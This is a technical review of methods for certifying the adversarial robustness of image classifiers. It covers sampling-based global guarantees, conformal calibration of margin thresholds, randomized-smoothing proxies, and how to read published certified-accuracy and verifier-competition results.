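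## Estimating a threshold from a large random sample

Lipschitz networks restrict the classifier's layers, and smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote. Blohm and colleagues leave the network unchanged but give a weaker guarantee, which they call probably approximately global robustness. "Approximately" allows for a few confident images that may be fragile, and "probably" allows for the risk of an unrepresentative sample. Images of pure noise seem to raise VHAGaR's exact thresholds, but they have little effect here unless the operator's source produces them.

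### From confidence to distance

The procedure starts with images drawn at random from the source. For each image x, Blohm and colleagues record the softmax confidence and the L∞ distance d(x) to the nearest image with a different predicted class. Neither number requires a label. For every threshold τ, they then look up the smallest distance among the sampled images with at least that confidence:

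$$M(\tau) = \min\{\,d(x) : x \text{ in the sample}, \; \text{conf}(x) \ge \tau\,\}$$

Take an invented sample of five images:

| Image | Confidence | Distance to nearest flip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.021 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.015 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.032 |

The map M is a step function that equals 0.004 for thresholds up to 0.72, then 0.015 up to 0.93, then 0.032 up to 0.98. Image C adds no step because the classifier is more confident about image D, and D is also easier to flip. An operator who wants protection against changes smaller than 0.015 finds that value in the map and sets the threshold just above 0.72.

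Five images reveal very little about the sixth, of course. The theory behind the method tells the operator how many are enough.

### Why image size does not matter

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold τ and a perturbation size ε before looking at any images. A counterexample is an image that the network classifies with confidence of at least τ, but whose predicted class can be changed by a perturbation smaller than ε. If at least one in 10,000 images from the source is a counterexample, the chance that s random draws contain none is at most $(1-0.0001)^s$. This bound drops below 0.5% at about 53,000 draws, regardless of the size of the images or the network.

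The map needs more, because its pairs of threshold and distance depend on the sample. Each pair uses the largest distance that the sample allows, and with infinitely many possible pairs, some could look safe by chance. An ε-net rules this out. It is a sample that, for a given family of regions, contains at least one point from every region whose probability is at least some fixed share. The name comes from writing that share as ε, but this report uses ν because ε already stands for the perturbation size. If the sample is an ε-net for the regions of counterexamples and contains no counterexample for a pair, counterexamples for that pair make up less than ν of the source.

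The number of random draws needed to produce a net depends on how flexibly the regions can pick out points. Each image can be plotted as a point, with distance on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. For any pair (ε, τ), the counterexamples are the points in the corner to the left of ε and at or above τ. Corners can pick out every subset of two points if one point is both farther right and higher than the other. They can't do this with three points, because any corner that contains the rightmost point and the lowest point contains all three. The family of corners therefore has a VC dimension of 2. Because each image has been reduced to two numbers, the calculation doesn't involve its pixels or the network's weights.

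The proof imagines a second sample of the same size s. If the first sample misses a region of probability ν or more, the second will almost certainly hit it at least νs/2 times. But if someone shuffles the two samples together and deals them out again, the chance that all those hits land in the second half is at most $2^{-\nu s/2}$. A corner can pick out at most $(2s)^2$ different groups of images from the pool, so the chance of failure is at most about

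$$(2s)^2 \cdot 2^{-\nu s/2}$$

For ν = 0.0001 and s = 989,534, this is 3.9 × 10¹² times 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 0.005. The sample has almost nineteen times as many images as a single fixed pair requires, but the operator can choose the threshold afterwards.

### The bound and the highest confidence it covers

The share ν refers to all images, whereas an operator wants to know about the confident ones. Dividing by the coverage converts one into the other. If at least a share $p_{\min}$ of images reach the threshold, then

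$$\Pr\big(d(X) < M(\tau) \;\big|\; \text{conf}(X) \ge \tau\big) \;<\; \frac{\nu}{p_{\min}}$$

Blohm and colleagues write this bound as ε/p_min. By their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the bound holds for every threshold up to a maximum $\tau_{\max}$ at once. They split δ equally between the risk that the sample is not a net and the risk of overestimating the coverage.

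The maximum exists because the coverage estimate comes from the same sample. Sort the s confidences from lowest to highest. Then $\tau_{\max}$ is the last one whose position in the list is below

$$s(1-p_{\min}) - \sqrt{2s(1-p_{\min})\ln(2/\delta)}$$

In the stricter of the two published settings, ν is 0.0001, and $p_{\min}$ and δ are both 1%. This setting requires 989,534 images and gives a bound of 0.0001/0.01, or 1%, with 99% confidence. The position is 976,416, which leaves 13,118 images, or 1.3% of the sample, above $\tau_{\max}$. The looser setting has ν = 0.0025, $p_{\min}$ = 5% and the same δ. It requires 31,635 images, but the bound rises to 5%, and 6.8% of the sample lies above $\tau_{\max}$.

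Above $\tau_{\max}$, the first setting still guarantees that fewer than one image in 10,000 is both confident and fragile, which is the kind of share that Kalita and Singh bound. But so few images are that confident that a large fraction of them could be fragile. At lower thresholds, more images are confident, so dividing by their share gives a tighter bound on the fraction of confident images that are fragile. With $p_{\min}$ set to 40% beforehand, the same million images would give a bound of 0.025%.

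An operator might also look up a distance for each new image at that image's confidence. The guarantee is then weaker, because an error on any step of the staircase counts. The share of all images that are more fragile than the map indicates is below ν times the number of steps. The longest staircase in the experiments had 60 steps, which gives 0.6%. Rounding the distances down merges steps, which tightens the bound.

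These probabilities apply only to clean images. An exact asymmetric threshold also protects the image the classifier receives, even if an attacker has already altered it. With an estimated threshold, a few confident images can still change class. An attacker does not choose images at random and could alter a low-confidence image until it becomes one of these exceptions, and the bound does not limit how often this succeeds.

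### Results on forty networks

Blohm and colleagues tested four network designs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks of each design, five in the ordinary way and five with TRADES, a method that trains against attacks. They then compared each map with 10,000 test images not used in training or sampling. They checked whether the share of confident test images below the map stayed within the bound at every threshold up to $\tau_{\max}$, and whether the number of test images below the map at their own confidence stayed within the limit set by the number of steps.

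In the table, "attack" means the stricter setting with distances computed with an attack, and "verifier" means the looser setting with distances computed with a formal verifier. The worst share is the highest observed at any threshold in any run.

| Network | Training | Distances from | Runs passing both checks | Worst share | Bound | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 39,000 weights | Ordinary | Verifier | 25 of 25 | 0% | 5% | 8.3 |
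| MNIST, 39,000 weights | TRADES | Verifier | 25 of 25 | 0.13% | 5% | 8.3 |
| MNIST, 1.7 million | Ordinary | Verifier | 15 of 15 | 0% | 5% | 245 |
| MNIST, 1.7 million | TRADES | Verifier | 13 of 15 | 0.34% | 5% | 246 |
| MNIST, 39,000 weights | Ordinary | Attack | 25 of 25 | 0.02% | 1% | 0.2 |
| MNIST, 39,000 weights | TRADES | Attack | 19 of 25 | 1.65% | 1% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 272,000 | Ordinary | Attack | 17 of 25 | 0.14% | 1% | 4.5 |
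| CIFAR-10, 272,000 | TRADES | Attack | 25 of 25 | 0.15% | 1% | 133 |
| CIFAR-10, 9.5 million | Ordinary | Attack | 25 of 25 | 0% | 1% | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, 9.5 million | TRADES | Attack | 22 of 25 | 1.70% | 1% | 308 |

Of the 230 runs, 211 passed, nine broke the 1% bound, and ten failed only the second check. Even the worst runs missed the bound by less than a percentage point. The maps clearly separated the TRADES networks from the ordinary ones.

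All runs used one desktop computer with a single graphics card. The sample size is the same for every network, but measuring each distance takes longer on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, measuring also takes longer on a TRADES network, probably because the attack has to go farther before the class changes.

Blohm and colleagues trace five of the six failures on the small MNIST network to a single set of sampling images, which may have been unrepresentative. They saw a similar pattern on the small CIFAR-10 network. Excluding the 50 runs on these two networks leaves 5 failures in 180 runs, or 2.8%, which they consider close to the permitted 1%. But they excluded those runs after seeing the failures, and the rate across all runs is 8.3%.

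### Noisy copies are not fresh images

The theorem assumes independent draws from the source, but the experiments did not use them. CIFAR-10 has far fewer images than the 989,534 that the stricter setting requires. Blohm's group therefore sampled repeatedly from the 20% of training images held out from each network's training and added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/256 to every pixel. For CIFAR-10, this produced almost a million images from 10,000 photographs, or about 99 noisy copies of each.

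A rough calculation suggests that this explains the failures better than bad luck does. If n independent images reach a threshold, a new image that reaches it is more fragile than all of them with probability at most 1/(n + 1). At $\tau_{\max}$, n is about 13,000, so almost none of the roughly 130 test images that reach this threshold should fall below the map. But if 99 copies of a photograph add little information to the original, n is closer to 130, and we should expect about one test image below the map, when two are enough to break the 1% bound. This would also explain why the failures cluster, since repeated runs on one set of photographs add new noise to the same originals.

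Using only independent images would make the guarantee much weaker. The same formula gives a ν of 0.72% for 10,000 such images. The bound would then be just under 1.5% for a threshold that half of all images pass, which may still be useful, but 72% for a threshold that only 1% pass. The theorem has a version for samples that differ from the real source by a known amount, but nobody has measured that amount for the noisy copies.

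An operator with a camera can collect a large sample more easily than a researcher with a benchmark can, because the images need no labels. Successive video frames are nearly copies of one another, though, so a sample made up of them would still contain too few independent images.

### Attack distances and verified distances

Finding the exact distance to the nearest flip is as hard as complete verification, so the experiments rely on approximations. What a result means depends on whether the approximation overestimates or underestimates the true distance.

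The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most favours a different class. On CIFAR-10, Blohm's group ran it for up to 500 steps of 0.1/256 per pixel and recorded the distance at which the class first changed. The attack may miss a closer flip. Even attacks designed to find the smallest change return only an upper limit on the true distance (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026). A map built this way can therefore overstate robustness. It guarantees only that this attack would find a flip closer than M(τ) for fewer than 1% of confident images.

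The verifier, auto_LiRPA, over-approximates the scores that images within a given distance can produce, and a binary search then finds a distance within which the class provably cannot change. This verified distance never exceeds the true distance, so whenever the true distance is below M(τ), the verified distance is too, and the bound holds against every possible attack. Because the verifier may understate the true distance, the threshold can be higher than necessary. Blohm and colleagues used the verifier only on MNIST, so all their CIFAR-10 results are relative to the attack.

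Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that the share of test images that withstand attacks is often much larger than the share certified as robust.

On networks small enough for an exact verifier, strong attacks come close to the true distance. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), a pool of strong attacks overestimated this distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The error was less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that a single attack was often within 6.6% to 13% of the true distance.

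These averages offer limited reassurance about a threshold, because the map depends on the most fragile of the confident images and a single large overestimate of an attack distance can raise it. A network with 9.5 million weights is also too large to check against the exact answer. Lowering every attack distance by, say, 10% before building the map seems a sensible precaution, but it does not prove that the result holds against other attacks.

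### Random changes instead of the worst change

Several other methods also sample images to assess a whole network, but they estimate how often random changes to an image substantially affect the network's output. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) applies random changes of up to 0.04 per pixel to sampled images of one class and estimates the probability that the network's confidence in that class moves by less than 0.07. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 weights, the estimates ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, and each class took under 21 minutes.

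A high score does not rule out an attack, because the changes that flip an image's label may occupy so little of its neighbourhood that random sampling misses them, while an attacker who follows the gradient finds them. The statistical guarantee is also weaker than in Blohm's method. With 100 images per class and scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound on the error of an average, allows up to a 61% chance that the average is more than five points too high. Levy and colleagues report error probabilities below 0.16% because they assume that the scores follow a bell curve and stay within five standard deviations of the mean. The differences between classes are much smaller than the five-point tolerance.

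In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose such scores as evidence for regulators, who would first set an acceptable failure probability. They state that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks and that its reliability depends on how the images were sampled. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the method's estimates were within 1% of exact counts. This is close enough to compare networks but far too coarse for the aviation limit that Levy and Perl cite, one failure in a billion hours.

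Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, solve the shortage of images by writing a program that generates them. For each tolerance t, their curve shows the share of images for which at most a fraction t of random changes causes an error. Because such errors can be extremely rare, they work towards them in stages, keeping the changed images that are closest to an error and producing new ones from those. The program can generate unlimited images, but the result applies to real images only to the extent that the generated ones resemble them.

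*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) also uses images from a generative model. It multiplies the correct class's lead in probability by 1.25 and averages the results as a certified L2 distance. An average cannot serve as a threshold, since a few very robust images can keep it high even when many others are fragile. The individual distances are also doubtful. An ordinary network that is almost certain of its answer would get a distance of about 1.25, yet the confidently classified CIFAR-10 image from Brau and colleagues reaches the decision boundary after a change of only 0.07. The score ranked networks in much the same order as attacks do, in a small fraction of the computing time, so it is more useful for comparing networks than for certifying one.

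## Calibrating a cheap threshold on unlabelled images

The stricter guarantee from Blohm's group requires almost a million images, partly because it has to hold for nearly every sample an operator might draw. Conformal methods need only a few hundred to a thousand unlabelled images, but their guarantee is weaker. They keep an error rate below a chosen level on average over future images and possible calibration samples. Two papers from late 2026 set thresholds this way, one for six everyday image operations and the other for attacks of limited L2 size. In both, deciding whether to certify an image after calibration takes one pass through the network.

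### Where the next value will rank

Suppose an operator has measured some quantity on nine images and is about to measure it on a tenth. If all ten come from the same source in random order, the tenth value is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so the chance that it exceeds the other nine is one in ten (less if there are ties). This holds for any quantity and any distribution of its values.

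The argument needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the values is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that this condition is weaker than independence. Independent draws from one source satisfy it, and so does a random sample without replacement from a fixed collection, such as a benchmark's test set. A camera's January images are not exchangeable with its July images if the light has changed. Training images are also unsuitable for calibration, because a network usually performs better on them than on new images.

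The general rule takes n calibration values and a permitted error rate β. It computes a position

$$m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$$

and uses the m-th smallest calibration value as the threshold $\hat q$. The next value can exceed $\hat q$ only if it ranks above position m among all n + 1 values, which has probability at most (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1), and this is never more than β. For 1,000 images and β = 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest value, and the chance of exceeding it is 50/1,001. With fewer than 19 images, m is larger than n, and the rule gives no finite threshold at 5%.

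One set of 1,000 images might still give a threshold that 5.7% of future images exceed, and another might give one that 4.3% exceed. The operator cannot tell which kind of set they have.

### Six operations and one margin threshold

Kalita and Singh apply this rule to the distance that an image's scores move under six mild operations. These are a rotation by 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75. If $\Delta_k(x)$ is the list of changes in the scores when operation k is applied to image x, they record for each calibration image

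$$R(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\max_k \|\Delta_k(x)\|_2$$

and take $\hat q$ from these values. The system then certifies a new image if its logit margin is above $\hat q$. Calibration needs no labels, because R depends only on the scores. A new image needs only its ordinary pass, because the system never computes the six altered copies.

The proof has three steps:

1. If operation k flips the image, some rival class has caught up with the top class, so the movement of those two scores has used up the whole margin γ(x). By the inequality behind the threshold for Lipschitz networks, this requires $\gamma(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta_k(x)\|_2 \le R(x)$.
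2. A certified image has $\gamma(x) > \hat q$. If it flips, then $\hat q < \gamma(x) \le R(x)$, so R(x) is above the threshold.
3. If the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, R(x) is above the threshold with probability at most β.

Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{the image is certified and some operation flips it}) \le \beta$$

Because the operator measures how far the scores move, the method needs no Lipschitz limit and works on ordinary networks, including transformers with attention. But the guarantee covers only these six operations, applied one at a time and at these strengths. It does not cover a rotation by 5 degrees or a blur followed by compression. It also does not cover attackers, who can search for a change that moves the scores much further than any of the six, and Kalita and Singh do not claim adversarial robustness.

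The six operations are still large changes in L2 distance, the measure that L2 certificates use. On photographs scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, the faint noise moves an image by about 2.6, nearly twenty times the radius of 0.14 common in certified results on ImageNet. Distance is also a poor guide to how disruptive an operation is. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moves images half as far as the brightness change but flips 21.7% of the predictions of convolutional networks (CNNs), compared with 2.8% for the brightness change.

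### No violations in 84 runs

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate on four CNNs and three vision transformers. They started with models trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer for each task. The tasks were CIFAR-10, STL-10 (which has somewhat larger photographs), a set of outdoor scenes, and the retinal scans in OCTMNIST. They repeated each combination of model and task three times, for a total of 84 runs, each with 1,000 images for calibration and another 1,000 for evaluation.

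| Permitted rate β | Share certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run | Runs above β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% | 0 of 84 |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 0 of 84 |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0 of 84 |

Coverage varied widely between settings. At β = 5%, the certificate covered 63.5% of STL-10 images for the transformers but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the CNNs, whose margins are small compared with how far their scores move. R takes the worst of the six operations for each image, so a single disruptive operation can raise the threshold for all six. A user whose images are never recompressed could leave JPEG out of the calibration, which would either lower the threshold or leave it unchanged.

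The observed error rates are far below the permitted ones because the first two steps of the proof are loose. A large movement of the scores rarely changes a certified image's predicted class. To do so, it must exceed that image's own margin as well as the threshold, and it must consist mostly of the top score falling and one other score rising. Usually the movement is spread over many classes. The third step is nearly exact. When Kalita and Singh checked how often R exceeded the threshold, the rate was significantly above β in 6 of the 84 runs, and chance alone would produce about 4.

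The theorem does not formally apply to the 21 runs on OCTMNIST. Their calibration images came from a part of the dataset with different class proportions from the test images, so the two sets were not exchangeable. The small rotation also left these low-resolution scans unchanged, so these runs effectively tested only five operations.

Certified images were also classified correctly more often than the rest (98.9% compared with 82.6% at β = 5%). The certificate is therefore a useful filter, but mainly because of the margin, and an operator who only wants to catch errors can use the margin or the softmax confidence without calibration. Part of the difference may also come from the mix of tasks, since the transformers had the most certified images on STL-10, where their overall accuracy was about 98%.

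The same measurements can give an estimated upper limit on the chance that an image's prediction flips under a particular operation. For an image with margin γ, this limit is the share of calibration images for which $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta_k\|_2$ was at least γ, plus an allowance for sampling error. The limit averaged 23.5% over all 84 runs, roughly four to five times the observed flip rate, and the observed rate never exceeded it in any of 5,040 groups of images with similar margins. Applying the limit to images with a particular margin assumes that their scores move about as far as those of other images. This appears to be roughly true for the CNNs, where movement and margin were almost uncorrelated.

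### Keeping the calibration valid under attack

The ranking argument fails if someone tampers with the new image, because a tampered image no longer comes from the same source as the calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues address this with random noise in a method called ProxC, short for proxy certificate. They build on the previous year's *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), which studied classifiers that return a list of labels guaranteed to include the right one with a stated probability. That paper's method kept the guarantee valid under attack with one noisy copy per image, and its lists were about as short as those from a method that needed 70 to 110 copies.

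ProxC is a low-compute substitute for randomized smoothing. It adds one random draw of noise to the received image, runs the network once, and accepts the image if its label's score is above a threshold λ. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies.

To choose λ, the operator first runs full smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled images and notes which ones it certifies at the desired radius r. Apart from a small sampling error, no change within that radius can flip a certified image, so only the uncertified images can lead to a false approval. The operator then adds one draw of noise to each image and records the score. Finally, λ goes as low as possible while

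$$\frac{1 + \text{number of uncertified images that pass}}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha_r, \qquad \alpha_r = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma\big)$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next image as an error in advance. α is the permitted rate of false approvals, σ is the noise level, and Φ is the bell-curve function from the smoothing formulas. For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the corrected level $\alpha_r$ is 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, at most 12 uncertified images can pass the threshold λ, compared with 24 at the uncorrected 5%.

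The correction leaves room for what an attack can do. Because of the noise, each image has some chance b of approval. The smoothing bound on how far a vote share can fall also limits how far an attack of size r can raise this chance:

$$b \;\to\; \text{at most } \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(b) + r/\sigma\big)$$

This function bends downwards, so the average of the raised chances is never more than the raised value of the average chance. If uncertified images account for approvals at an average rate of at most $\alpha_r$ before the attack, they account for at most

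$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_r) + r/\sigma\big) = \alpha$$

afterwards. Even if an attacker makes the most harmful permitted change to every image, on average at most 5% of images are both flipped and approved.

The bound requires fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict. If the noise is fixed and known, an attacker can choose a change that exploits it. The bound also covers only a single submission, and an attacker who resubmits the same image gets a new draw each time. Finally, the clean images must be exchangeable with the calibration images, so the bound offers little protection against an attacker who deliberately submits fragile images.

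### On its own or with a fallback

An operator can run ProxC in standalone mode, where the system abstains on every image ProxC rejects, or in fallback mode, where it runs full smoothing on those images. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared both modes with full smoothing on ImageNet at r = 0.14, using a ResNet-50 network and a permitted rate of 5%.

| Method | Share certified | False approvals | Passes to certify | Passes in total |
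|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.1% | – | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC, standalone | 56.1% | 2.3% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, fallback | 72.4% | 2.3% | 779 | 829 |

Standalone ProxC keeps four fifths of the certified images with about a fortieth of the passes. Certified accuracy drops from 56.1% to 48.5%, which is still above LipNeXt's 41.2% at almost the same radius. However, LipNeXt's guarantee is pointwise and allows no false approvals.

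The false approvals in the table are images that ProxC approved and full smoothing did not certify. Some of them may be robust, because full smoothing misses some robust images. They are also why the fallback appears to certify more than full smoothing. The fallback's unrounded share, 72.35%, is the 70.06% from full smoothing plus the 2.29% of false approvals, so the additional images are not a real gain.

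The average of 829 passes with the fallback also seems slightly too low. It corresponds to a rejection rate of 39.9%, which Zargarbashi and colleagues list in a separate table, but a method that approves 56.1% of images rejects 43.9%. At that rate, the average would be about 907 passes, or 2.2 times fewer than full smoothing instead of 2.4.

ProxC becomes less useful as the radius grows, because $\alpha_r$ shrinks quickly. At r = 0.5, $\alpha_r$ is 0.4%, and the standalone version certified 29.0% of the ImageNet images, compared with 54.7% for full smoothing. The fallback saved only a quarter of the passes at that radius. At r = 0.75, calibration found no usable threshold. A variant with heavier calibration draws 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image and computes the worst case for each image separately, which avoids the loss from averaging. With a vision transformer, this variant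 raised the certified share from 47.6% to 56.0% at r = 0.38 and still certified 38.9% at r = 0.75. It needs no more passes than the original to check a new image.

The researchers also attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to defeat smoothing. At r = 0.12, ProxC approved 44.9% of the attacked images, and false approvals made up 0.7% of all images, well below the permitted 5%. The result is an average over only two calibration runs.

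### From an average to the approved images

Both methods count errors as a share of all images. To bound how often accepted images flip, an operator has to divide by coverage, as with Blohm's bound:

$$\Pr(\text{flip} \mid \text{certified}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{certified and flipped})}{\Pr(\text{certified})} \le \frac{\text{permitted rate}}{\text{coverage}}$$

| Setting | Permitted among all images | Share certified | Permitted among certified images |
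|---|---|---|---|
| No-flip certificate, transformers on STL-10 | 5% | 63.5% | 7.9% |
| ProxC standalone, ImageNet, r = 0.14 | 5% | 56.1% | 8.9% |
| No-flip certificate, all 84 runs | 5% | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| No-flip certificate, CNNs on CIFAR-10 | 5% | 1.2% | 100% |

For the CNNs on CIFAR-10, the guarantee would hold even if every certified image flipped, so the method could satisfy it by certifying the 1.2% of images that flip most easily.

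The rates in the experiments were much lower. Over all 84 runs, about one certified image in a thousand flipped. For ProxC on ImageNet, 4.1% of the approved images lacked a full certificate. These results are encouraging, but they come from particular test sets, and the flip rate mostly reflects settings with high coverage. A CNN run on CIFAR-10 certified only about a dozen images. Three flips, the most in any run, would be a quarter of those, but only about 0.5% of the 635 images that a transformer typically certified on STL-10.

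A smaller β lowers the permitted rate among certified images, because coverage falls more slowly than β. At β = 1%, the no-flip certificate still covered 12.6% of images on average, so the permitted rate drops from 21.6% to 7.9%.

The division is only approximate, because the share certified also changes from one calibration set to the next. According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), this random denominator makes errors among accepted cases harder to bound than errors among all cases. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, treat bounding each as a separate goal. A limit on errors among all cases suits an operator who can tolerate a fixed amount of total harm, but they warn that a system can meet that limit while accepting a few risky cases. An operator who wants only low-risk cases to pass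 needs a limit on errors among accepted cases.

Bai and Jin also offer a method for that. It uses calibration data to give each new case a non-negative score such that the score times the case's error averages at most one. Accepting only cases with high enough scores then keeps the expected error per accepted case below the chosen level. They tested it on drug discovery, health predictions and language models. It looks suitable for the six image operations, since a program can check without the correct label whether an operation changes the classifier's prediction on a calibration image. The number of images it would accept is unknown.

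A limit on the share of approved images that lack a full certificate would still be an average over all classes, and fragile images are not spread evenly across them. For ProxC on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, the share was 6% overall, 3.8% for ships and about 12% for cats and deer, which ProxC also approved least often. Most of these false approvals had scores just above the threshold. About one in ten images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88 was a false approval, compared with one in a thousand in the top tenth of scores.

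A separate threshold for each class would even this out, but each class would then need its own calibration images. At r = 0.14 and a permitted rate of 5%, the formula for λ results in no approvals for a class with fewer than 36 calibration images. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would therefore need at least 36,000 images, each of which has to go through full smoothing once.

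## Reading and checking published certified results

Papers that compare robust networks usually report certified accuracy rather than a confidence threshold. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust at one perturbation size. Every other image lowers the figure equally, whether the network mislabels it, an attack can change its predicted label, or the verifier runs out of time.

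### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Many papers print a second percentage, accuracy under attack. This is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a particular attack fails to flip. Attacks miss some flips and verifiers miss some robust images, so Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, treat the two percentages as the ends of an interval:

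$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The networks averaged 64.4% certified accuracy and 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. For about 6% of the images, AutoAttack found no change that flips the prediction, but there is no proof that none exists.

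The interval was far wider for a network of the same design that De Palma also trained, but only against attacks. It classified 88.2% of clean images correctly and 73.3% under attack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, with a limit of ten minutes per image. This network may well be more robust than the certified ones, but the proofs are too hard to find.

The figure also depends on the verifier. Maleki and Adibi tested a small MNIST network whose accuracy under attack was 48%. A fast verifier certified 14% of the images and a slower one 22%. Running the slower verifier only on the images the fast one had not certified brought the total to 36%, in less than half the time the slower one needed alone. Since 36 is the sum of 14 and 22, the two must have certified almost entirely different images.

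### Which images the figure covers

A certified accuracy of 64.4% on CIFAR-10 means that roughly 6,440 of the 10,000 test photographs were proven robust. For new photographs from the same source, the figure is only an estimate, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. To find out which new photographs are robust with De Palma's networks, an operator has to run the verifier on each one for up to ten minutes.

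A poor choice of test images can distort certified accuracy. Because verification takes so long, De Palma compared the certified networks with the attack-trained ones on only the first 500 test images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small colour pictures in 200 classes, one certified network had a certified accuracy of 32.6% on those images and an accuracy under attack of 32.3%. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same images, but here the accuracy under attack was measured on more images. In the main results, certified accuracy averaged only 27.6%.

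For ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the first 500 images in the file gave 5.6%, compared with 14.1% in the main results. A random sample of 500 would almost never be that far off, so these images were evidently not typical. They may all come from a few classes.

### Current figures

The table lists recent results. Those for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST come from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025), which presents a certifier for Lipschitz-limited networks.

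| Dataset | Allowed change | Source | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2, 0.3 | Tobler and colleagues | 98.4% | – | 95.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L2, 0.25 | Tobler and colleagues | 89.1% | – | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, extra images | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | De Palma | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | De Palma | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
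| TinyImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | De Palma | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | L∞, 1/255 | De Palma | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |

Rows that use different distance measures are not comparable. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the same amount, the L∞ guarantee of 2/255 covers changes about three times as large as the L2 guarantee of 36/255 does. But only the L2 guarantee covers a change of 36/255 to a single value.

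Certification also lowers accuracy. At 8/255, De Palma's certified networks classify 55% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78% for the network trained only against attacks. De Palma notes that Lipschitz-based networks do better than these ReLU networks at this perturbation size.

Instead of certified accuracy, some papers report the share of all images with a certificate, including those the network misclassifies. For a CIFAR-10 network that Tobler and colleagues tested at an L2 distance of 0.141, this share was 46.1%, while certified accuracy was 36.0%.

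### What verifiers can settle

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests how often verifiers reach an answer. Its organisers run competing programs on the same problems, using hardware of equal price. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports the results of seven programs on 25 sets of problems. The next edition was due in Lisbon in July 2026, according to VNN-COMP's website.

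Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit chosen by whoever proposed the problem. A program gains 10 points for a correct answer, either a proof or a flip, and loses 150 for a wrong one. A timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown" scores zero, so guessing raises a program's expected score only if more than 94% of its guesses are right.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which follows linear bounds through the network and splits a problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose. Its results on five sets of image problems were:

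| Problems | Proved robust | Flip found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two convolutional networks | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, one convolutional network | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, fully connected networks | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the α,β-CROWN team, which itself proposed the first three sets, removed images that a fast method could already verify. For the transformers, it also removed images whose predicted class a strong attack could change.

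A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, though some of those problems allowed a change to only one pixel. For the transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 weights, three in eight problems remained undecided after 100 seconds each.

A longer time limit, a faster computer or a better verifier can therefore raise a network's certified accuracy without any change to the network.

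### Wrong answers

If a verifier reports a flip, anyone can check it by running the network on the altered image. A report that no flip exists is much harder to check. Unless the organisers already know the answer, they learn that such a report is wrong only when another program finds a flip.

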